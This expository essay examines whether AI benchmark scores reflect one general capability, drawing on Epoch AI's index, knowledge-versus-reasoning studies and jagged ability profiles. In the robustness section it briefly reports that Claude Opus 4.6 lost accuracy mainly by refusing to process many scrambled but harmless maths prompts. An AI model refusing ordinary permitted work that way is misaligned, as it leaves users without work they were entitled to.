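Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out, gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

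Epoch AI estimates models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties together, on a scale where a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. This lets it compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

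If models' abilities were largely independent, no single number could predict a model's scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index, which then combined 39 benchmarks, matched the actual scores very well. In a principal component analysis of the underlying data, one component accounted for about half of the variance. All the benchmarks listed for that component had similar positive weights, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions.

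The second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

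Many models had no scores on many of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of the five most similar models. This probably makes the data look somewhat more orderly than they are, but it does not obviously explain why one company's models cluster at one end of the second component.

### Why a correlation across models is different

People in a typical study grew up largely independently of each other, but many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models. Suppose that 4,000 entries come from 40 base models with 100 variants each, and that the scores of variants of the same base correlate at 0.8. For estimating an average, those entries provide only about as much information as 50 independent models. Hardy and colleagues correct for this dependence when they estimate the effects of size and tuning,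 but their comparison of the six structures is more exposed to it. Even models from rival companies share much of their training text and many of their methods.

The main problem with studying leading models is that there are so few. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which use only the order of the models, between 15 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks from different subjects, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same subject. These figures are similar, which is evidence for a general factor. But any one of the correlations may be very imprecise. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.98, even if the models are independent.

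Models also come from generations that differ enormously in ability, and this alone can create a correlation between tests. For example, an older generation might average 20 on each of two tests and an equally large newer one 80 on each, with a standard deviation of 5 on both tests and no correlation between them within either generation. Scores would then be strongly correlated across the two generations combined, but a model's score on one test would not help predict how it compares with its contemporaries on the other.

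Now pool the two generations. The overall average is 50, and each generation's average is 30 points away from it on both tests. This contributes 30² = 900 to the variance of each test and 900 to their covariance, the measure of how far they vary together. The scatter inside the generations adds 5² = 25 to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The pooled correlation is

900 / (900 + 25) ≈ 0.97

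The gap between the generations produces the entire correlation. Even if the averages were only 45 and 55, the pooled correlation would still be 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5.

Real data have the same problem to a lesser degree. Epoch AI gives the example of Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete and covers models released from 2019 to 2025. Models released that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

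Krakauer's study covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks. On those five, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. To try to remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. The average correlation between benchmarks dropped from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share to 77%, so release date explained some, but far from all, of the pattern.

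Among those 19 models, a model that scored above the trend line for its release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others. This is better evidence of a general factor than the raw correlations, but it doesn't establish that the leading models of any one month differ in a general ability. A straight line removes the trend only roughly, and models released in the same month can differ greatly in size.

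Comparing only similar models has the opposite problem, because correlations shrink when the models differ less in ability. Suppose one ability determines the scores on two tests, apart from random error with a standard deviation of 5 on each. Across all models, the ability has a standard deviation of 20, and the tests correlate at 400/(400 + 25) = 0.94. Among the leading models, the ability has a standard deviation of only 3, and the correlation is 9/(9 + 25) = 0.26. The tests still measure the same ability with the same accuracy, but most of the differences in scores among the leading models come from random error.

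A low correlation among rival models is weak evidence that their abilities no longer rise and fall together. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 0.43 among four models from September 2024 onwards, and suggests that newer models specialise more. Four models are too few to show this. Their scores on some of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate. Running each benchmark several times would show how much of the decline random error could explain.

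Krakauer's other evidence of specialisation also has a statistical problem. After subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction makes most of them negative. The component weighted the benchmarks nearly equally, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and a high remainder on one test requires low remainders on others. For five tests with similar remaining variance, this forces an average correlation of about −0.25.

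The pairs that stand out from that average are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science had a remaining correlation of 0.59, and school arithmetic and short programming tasks had one of 0.53. Deep reasoning and routine execution may well be different abilities in these models, although a sample of 19 is too small to show this with much certainty.

### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

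Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the general factor, if it is real. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve models only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay for progress in every domain.

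In the deep world, research ability should rise with benchmark scores even if nobody trains for it. In the contingent world, benchmark scores could still predict research ability, because a company with enough money to improve chemistry, law and coding can usually afford to improve research as well. But the correlation would then depend on the company's budget and priorities, so the prediction would fail for a model whose developer had spent heavily on improving exam scores and neglected research.

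Skill at one task has come with skill at others in some AI systems but not in all. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better than any human player and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further targeted investment. Epoch AI sees better evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if general ability were enough for every task. This isn't conclusive either, because training on one industry's tasks might also improve performance on many others.

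Epoch AI has since measured these differences between companies more directly. For its mathematics index, Math-ECI, it keeps the estimated difficulty and slope of each benchmark and recalculates the model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. SWE-ECI does the same for software engineering. A model with a general score of 155 and a Math-ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Because Epoch AI scales these indexes to rise at the same pace as the general one, they can show a model's relative strengths but not whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

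Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude, including recent ones, have been better at software engineering than their general scores imply. They have tended to be worse at mathematics than those scores imply, but the gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores. A pattern that lasts for several generations is unlikely to be noise. It could reflect Anthropic's choice of training data, and the smaller gap in mathematics could mean that the company has since worked on improving Claude's mathematics.

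Whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 looks more capable also depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (September 2026) reports a general score of 166 for OpenAI's Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra had a record Math-ECI of 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

These gaps are small compared with progress over time. Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software engineering equals less than three months of progress. That lead is still larger than Astra's two-point lead overall, which is smaller than the usual uncertainty in such scores. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 162, with an interval from 159 to 165. The general score is therefore much more useful for distinguishing a model from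 its predecessor of two years earlier, which it does very well, than for choosing between Fable 5.1 and Astra. The domain scores would be a better guide only if they tracked performance on machine learning research tasks more closely than the general score does.

Hardy and colleagues' results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Making a model larger raises many scores at once, as expected in the deep world, but tuning can raise one ability while leaving others unchanged or making them worse, as expected in the contingent world. If so, the correlations between benchmarks should depend on how developers divide their effort between larger models and targeted training, and they could weaken if developers shift towards targeted training.

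In August 2026, Epoch AI still treated it as an open question whether abilities rise and fall together across models. Its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two reasons to think that models' reasoning transfers beyond the tasks they trained on. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, although their developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. They also write large programs nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in popular ones.

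A more decisive test would be to create benchmarks for unusual tasks and see whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know everything a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make exceptions to the general factor seem more common than they are. The secret game and the programming tasks both have answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI is less sure how well training transfers to tasks whose results are hard to check, which include much of research.

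## Knowledge without the skill that accompanies it in people

In people, detailed knowledge of a subject such as organic chemistry is evidence of years of practice and an ability to learn, both of which help in research.

Language models acquire facts very differently from people. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a small model, on about 10 trillion tokens, roughly 5,000 times as much text as a person would read by age 20 if they spent every waking hour reading at 250 words a minute. Pretraining rewards a correct prediction of the next token, whether the model inferred it or repeated it from a sentence in its training data.

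Much of a model's skill at reasoning and using tools comes from training after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before it answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) calls pretraining and reasoning "two axes of intelligence". The two overlap, because pretraining on worked solutions also teaches some reasoning, but a developer can spend much more on one than the other.

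### Why facts need large models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives a reason to expect that how much a model knows will not closely match how well it reasons. A model can store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so its size limits how many facts it can hold. The year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits, since there are roughly 500 plausible years and 2⁹ = 512. The model has to store that year because it can't be derived from general principles. A model that has learned a method for solving quadratic equations, however, can apply it to any number of them without storing each answer.

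At 2 bits per parameter, Phi-4's 14 billion parameters can hold 28 billion bits, or 3.5 gigabytes. Its training data contained more than 3 trillion tokens, not counting repeats, so the model could store less than a hundredth of a bit per token. Better training can improve reasoning in a model of this size, but it can't add many more facts.

Li tested this with 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity. Across 93 open models, the logarithm of the parameter count explained 91% of the variance in accuracy. The fit is partly a result of how Li selected the questions, because Li dropped those that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. But *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a similar relationship in 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, where size explained 79% of the variance. Llama models recalled more than their size predicted, while Gemma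 and Qwen models recalled less, so training matters too.

Li also compared how scores on two other benchmarks changed over time among models of the same size. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short questions, mostly about obscure facts, such as the margin of victory in a 1906 British by-election. GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 percentage points a month, and SimpleQA scores rose by 0.03. The SimpleQA estimate is based on only 10 models, but scores on Li's own questions, which covered 100 models, did not improve significantly over time either.

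A model's knowledge also depends on how often its training text repeats each fact. For prominent places and institutions, models in Li's study gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time, probably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened. A knowledge score therefore largely reflects how often the facts appeared in training and how much the model can store. Both vary far more between models than between people. The largest model Li used to fit the relationship has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

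### Strong reasoning with weak recall, and the reverse

Phi-4 is the clearest case of strong reasoning with weak recall. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe a training mixture in which 40% of the tokens were *synthetic data*, text written by other AI models, much of it exercises and worked reasoning. Another 15% were AI rewrites of web pages. They compared Phi-4 with six other models:

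| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 56.1 | 84.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 88.1 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 49.1 | 86.3 | 20.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 49.0 | 85.3 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 42.9 | 79.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9 | 81.8 | 9.9 |
| Phi-3 (14 billion) | 31.2 | 77.9 | 7.6 |

Of the seven models, Phi-4 had the best GPQA score and the worst SimpleQA score. The two scores correlate at 0.61 across the other six models and at 0.26 with Phi-4 included. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but this shows how easily one developer's choice of training data can weaken a correlation that looked useful.

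Phi-4's SimpleQA score somewhat understates what it knows. Microsoft trained it to decline questions it would probably get wrong, and some of those guesses would have been right. Abdin and colleagues estimate that models like Phi-4 can answer 5 to 10% of the questions, which is still far below GPT-4o's score.

A more important qualification is that Phi-4 has a lot of scientific knowledge. It scored only 3.3 points below GPT-4o on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. It lacks the more obscure facts. This makes exam knowledge even weaker evidence of ability, since a small model can store most of what a broad exam covers.

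Comparisons between companies' models can't show what caused the difference, but Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic data and compared it with a Phi-3 model of about the same size whose training data also included web text. The synthetic-only model scored 4.9 points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 12.1 points higher on a programming test, but 14.8 points lower on trivia questions. Its synthetic data was newer than Phi-3's, so better material may explain some of the gain. Later training also had uneven effects, with Phi-4 gaining 8.8 points on GPQA and losing 0.7 on SimpleQA between an early stage of fine-tuning and its final version.

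OpenAI's open models show a similar pattern. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), gpt-oss-20b, with 21 billion parameters, performs about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini on common benchmarks. Yet OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it answered only 6.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly. For comparison, o3-mini answered 15% correctly. Refusals can't explain gpt-oss-20b's score, because it answered 91.4% of the questions incorrectly.

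GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest chat model, recalled more facts than o3-mini but did worse at competition mathematics. It answered 62.5% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, about four times o3-mini's share. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, it scored 36.7%, compared with 87.3% for o3-mini. OpenAI had trained o3-mini to reason at length before answering, whereas GPT-4.5 answered directly.

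The two abilities are related, even though a model can be strong in one and weak in the other. GPT-4.5 also did much better on the AIME than the older GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%, so more pretraining probably helped its mathematics too. o3-mini's advantage did not extend to every kind of technical work. It beat GPT-4.5 by 61% to 38% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but lost by 10.8% to 32.6% on SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark. A contest score can therefore be as misleading about practical skill as a knowledge score.

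### Knowledge and model size in 2026

Questions about by-election trivia are a poor test of professional knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis built to measure knowledge in fields such as law, health and engineering. An automated system drafted 6,000 questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models answer without search or other tools.

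The benchmark's net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. A model that gets 60% right and 40% wrong scores 20, while one that gets 40% right and declines to answer the rest scores 40, although it has less knowledge. Jackson and colleagues found that general capability did not reliably predict the net score, but this partly reflects how often models decline to answer instead of guessing. Accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, is a better measure of knowledge.

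The highest accuracy rose from 39% in November 2025 to 57% by April 2026, a score Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 68%. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that most models could already answer, so the real improvement is probably larger. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, compared with 46 for Fable 5.1.

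Fable 5.1 is also one of the most capable models overall, so knowledge and general ability can still go together. Most leading developers don't publish parameter counts, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from larger models.

Open models allow a more direct comparison. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that larger open models tended to be more accurate, though their net scores were not always better. General capability depends much less on size. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's general index in August. That was one point behind a model with 753 billion parameters and another with 1.7 trillion. If recall still increases with size, the Qwen model should recall far fewer facts than either of the larger models.

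*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in 16 small and mid-sized open models on 24 benchmarks. Within each family, knowledge improved more consistently with size than reasoning did. The models also differed in architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### How researchers separate recall from reasoning

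A correct answer can come from working through a problem or from having seen a very similar one. To tell these apart, researchers change a problem so that the remembered answer is wrong or hard to find, while the reasoning stays about as hard.

The simplest change is to the names and numbers. GSM-Symbolic, developed by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, does this with templates made from 100 school arithmetic problems. According to *GSM-SEM* (2026), a related test, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant sentences, which some models worked into their solutions. Early results were often poor. In another test, changing the order of the facts in a problem cut accuracy by over 30%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

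That study applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. This time only the performance of GPT-4o mini, the small 2024 model, collapsed when the researchers added distracting material. Stronger models also coped with most changes to format and wording. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that on harder, olympiad-style problems, rewording, renaming variables or adding irrelevant details can still make some frontier models fail.

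Access to tools doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) tested one model on GSM-Symbolic and found that writing code to solve the problems was the least robust method. If the model misreads a problem, the computer runs the wrong calculation exactly as written.

Failures on altered problems can be hard to interpret because new numbers may make the arithmetic harder and an extra clause may add a step. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the numbers, logic and answers of AIME problems and changed only the text. For example, they reversed the word order or wrote the problem in a zigzag across a grid, and told the model how to decode it.

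GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average across 13 such changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts.

These results measure robustness to strange text more than memory. A model may fail because it can't reassemble words from single letters, which is difficult for a system that reads tokens. If it does decode the text, it has recovered the original problem and could still produce a memorized answer.

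*Counterfactual rules* are a better test of memory because they make the familiar answer wrong. In base nine, for example, 27 + 15 is 43, and a system that only recalls ordinary sums will answer 42. In one mild version of this, Golikov and colleagues replace words with their opposites and define the new meanings, so that "most" means "least". All the models handled changes of vocabulary relatively well, but these changes leave the rules of arithmetic unchanged.

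Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", making that the right answer. Accuracy fell sharply on a set of science questions, but changed little when "none of the above" was added as an extra wrong option. This suggests that the models often recognised the right option without being able to rule out the others. But "none of the above" is seldom the right answer in ordinary exams, so the models may instead have learned to avoid it.

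Wang and colleagues also used a simple classifier to predict the correct option from the internal states of three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, before the models began to answer. For one of the Qwen models, the classifier beat always choosing the most common answer by 69 percentage points on the science questions but by only 11 on mathematics problems. This fits the idea that models retrieve facts at once but have to work out mathematics step by step. The contrast was much weaker on the other two tests, with gains of 22 points on biomedical knowledge and 18 on logic.

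The best evidence that a model hasn't memorised the answers comes from questions written after its training. Abdin and colleagues tested Phi-4 on the American school mathematics contests of November 2024, held after they had collected its training data. It averaged about 90 out of 150, compared with 30 for random guessing, and beat much larger models. New contest problems can still resemble old ones, so a good score doesn't show how a model would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

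### Do models only recall?

Some critics make a serious argument that language models don't reason at all. The trillions of tokens in their training data include solutions to almost every standard type of problem, so a model could find the closest match, substitute the new names and numbers, and produce something that looks like reasoning. This would explain why early models did well on familiar problems but badly when an irrelevant sentence made the match harder to find.

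Phi-4 and o3-mini solve more problems than models with far better factual recall, which suggests that recall alone doesn't explain problem-solving ability. A critic could reply that SimpleQA measures memory for trivia, while Phi-4 trained on an enormous number of worked exercises. That objection is fair, so the paired scores don't settle the question.

Results from varying how a model answers are harder to dismiss. When Wang and colleagues told their 16 models to reason step by step, reasoning scores rose in 14, a statistically significant improvement overall. Knowledge scores rose in only 9, with no significant change overall. The instruction added no facts to the models' stored knowledge, so the improvement must have come from how they used what they had. GPT-5.4's small losses on altered problems and Phi-4's success in a new contest also count against the claim that models have knowledge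 without the skill. AI systems have since proved previously unproved theorems.

A critic could still say that models only recall and recombine methods, but mathematicians do a lot of that too. In this form, the claim no longer implies that models will fail on new problems, so it gives no reason to expect them to be bad at research.

A knowledge score alone is weak evidence of a model's skill. Suppose research success correlates with reasoning at 0.6, and knowledge predicts research success only through reasoning. In the six models other than Phi-4, scores on GPQA (reasoning) and SimpleQA (knowledge) correlate at 0.61, so knowledge would correlate with research success at 0.6 × 0.61 = 0.37. Including Phi-4 lowers the correlation between the two scores to 0.26, and knowledge would then correlate with research success at 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.16. Under these assumptions, the knowledge score adds nothing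 to the forecast if the reasoning score is already available.

Knowledge probably still adds something in practice, because it is useful in itself. Models can look up many facts, but they have to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of "MCP", a standard for connecting models to tools. A model asked about it that doesn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Similarly, a researcher who has never heard of a relevant method won't know to search for it, however well they reason.

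## Uneven ability profiles and why averages mislead

Phi-4 has excellent science scores but almost no memory for obscure facts, a combination that would seem odd in a person. People have strengths and weaknesses too, but a model has an *uneven*, or *jagged*, profile if its abilities vary more than a person's usually do and if its order of tasks from easiest to hardest differs from a person's. It may fail a task that most people can do easily and succeed at one that experts fail.

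Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularized the idea with a 2023 field experiment on management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between these two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the term's history, traces "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024.

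The kinds of gaps have since changed. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who co-wrote the 2023 paper, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reports that its weaknesses are now mainly lapses of taste and judgement rather than simple errors or made-up facts. He asked it to turn a famously hard 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden into an enjoyable website. He found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

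This is one user's experience, and Mollick admits it's sometimes hard to tell a weakness in the model from a vague request. But if he is right, exams will miss many of the remaining gaps, because they mostly check whether answers are correct.

### Measuring the spread

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind compare a model with people on each task i:

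zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's score and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of people's scores. They cap z at, for example, 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman result can't dominate. Their *jaggedness index* J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores. A model that is equally far above people at everything has a J of 0.

In the paper's two-task example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on the 2025 AIME and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles, so J was 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, and J fell to 0.91.

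Correlations between human test scores show how unusual these profiles would be in a person. If two tests correlate at 0.5, the gap between someone's two z-scores has a standard deviation of 1. About 0.25% of people would then have a gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and about 7% would have one as large as Gemini 3 Pro's. These gaps probably understate how uneven both models were, because their mathematics scores are compared with those of people who qualified for the AIME. Compared with ordinary adults, the models would score much further above average in mathematics.

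Benchmark scores can correlate strongly across models even when each model's abilities are uneven. If every model is far better at mathematics than at visual puzzles, relative to people, an average score can still rank the models correctly, but it is a poor guide to how any of them compares with a person who has the same average.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, found that six systems from Google and OpenAI shared an uneven ability profile. They had two AI models rate the demands that about 19,500 benchmark questions place on abilities such as factual memory and planning, then estimated each system's abilities from the questions it answered correctly. The systems were generally strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in reasoning about objects and actions. On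 the study's logarithmic scale, average ability ranged from 0.29 for keeping track of objects to 5.59 for factual memory, while the systems' overall levels ranged only from about 2.6 to 3.7.

Some of that spread may come from the scale, because a high demand for memory isn't necessarily equivalent to a high demand for planning. Raw accuracy varied much less, from 46% on questions that involve tracking objects to 65% on those that involve social understanding. Still, Prunty and colleagues rightly point out that employers test the specialist skills that distinguish candidates and take basic perception, reasoning and communication for granted, which is reasonable for adults but not for AI systems.

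### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
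| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. No healthy adult has a profile like that, since learning mathematics requires remembering it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore warn that the total score can mislead. A system with 90 points but no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia and have to relearn its situation in every conversation.

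Developers can work around this weakness by giving the model more text or letting it search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness without removing it, especially in work that builds on days or weeks of experience. This matters for defining general intelligence, but less for forecasting research performance, which depends only on how well the workaround performs.

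Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the points at all, because it lets a strength cancel out a complete inability. He replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean of the n ability scores sᵢ, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

Mₚ = ((1/n) Σᵢ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The generalised mean with exponent p is the ordinary average when p = 1, and lower values of p penalise weak abilities more. Averaging the results for all p from −1 to 1 gives GPT-5 a score of 24, down from the total of 58 that Fourati uses.

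Fourati's measure depends too heavily on one ability. For any negative p, a single zero makes the whole mean zero, so GPT-5 gets almost nothing from the negative half of the range. Raising its memory score from 0 to 30 out of 100 would add 3 points to the ordinary average but about 30 to Fourati's measure. A single number can't show whether a system is mediocre at everything or excellent at everything except memory, so Hendrycks and colleagues are right to recommend reporting the whole profile.

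Other critics focus on what the ten abilities leave out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the precise comparison with a well-educated adult, but notes that the definition doesn't say whether performing well when prompted is enough. This matters for research because researchers have to decide for themselves what to do next. The forum post *a bad definition of agi* describes a model that made a requested change and called it a bad idea only when asked afterwards. Its author thinks models lack something that most people have, though nobody has defined it precisely.

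As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project site still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a similar profile of ten faculties, in which each score is the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms.

Newer models' scores still vary widely across benchmarks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench. But without human scores on both, the gap may only mean that AutomationBench is harder for everyone.

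### Questions that are hard for people and for models

A student who can solve the hard questions in an exam can usually solve the easy ones too. We can expect the same of a model only if the same questions are hard for it.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) compared models' answers with how difficult the questions were for people on two American medical exams, one for doctors and one for physician assistants. The best single-model measure was the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which correlated with human difficulty at 0.33 on the doctors' exam and 0.39 on the physician assistants' exam. Marking answers right or wrong gave a correlation of at most 0.27 on the physician assistants' exam.

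A model's correlation of 0.27 is weak evidence that its order of difficulty is unusual, because a single student's answers would also correlate weakly with the share of students who answer each question correctly. Suppose that share averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across questions. If a typical student's chance on each question equals that share, their right and wrong answers will correlate with it at only 0.33.

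Combining many models removes most of this noise. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets to estimate how difficult the questions were for models. It compared these estimates with indicators of difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak or absent. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one set of school arithmetic problems, but at −0.08 in one set of competition problems. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between how difficult mathematics questions were for 35 models and how the questions were rated on a scale designed for human contests.

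These human measures of difficulty are weak because a question for older pupils or with more steps isn't always one that more people get wrong. Comparisons with real students are better evidence, but their results vary. Zeinfeld and colleagues found that chatbots and students missed very different questions on a chemistry test. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, however, cites a test on which GPT-3.5 reproduced the human order of difficulty with a correlation of 0.87. An examiner therefore has to check each test separately.

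Training may be one reason the order differs. Kordi and colleagues split a dataset into tenths by difficulty and fine-tuned small models on one tenth at a time. The models improved most on questions about as difficult as those they had trained on, and sometimes got worse at much easier or harder ones. Training a model on very hard problems therefore may not make it better at easy ones.

### What people infer from one answer

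People who use a model rarely consult its ability profile. They see it answer a few questions and guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this the *human generalization function*, written b(x | x′, f), which is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after they have seen its answer to another question x′.

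Researchers asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. People didn't change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change was likely.

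The changes followed a pattern that a small language model could learn from the survey data. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, the model ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then used this model of human beliefs to check how well people's expectations would fit eight language models. They scored each expectation by

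y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the language model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the expected chance of success, and α is how much mistakes matter. They rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, which suits someone who would use a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 came first with 0.569 and the much weaker Alpaca last with 0.466. With α = 99, for someone who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca first with 0.392.

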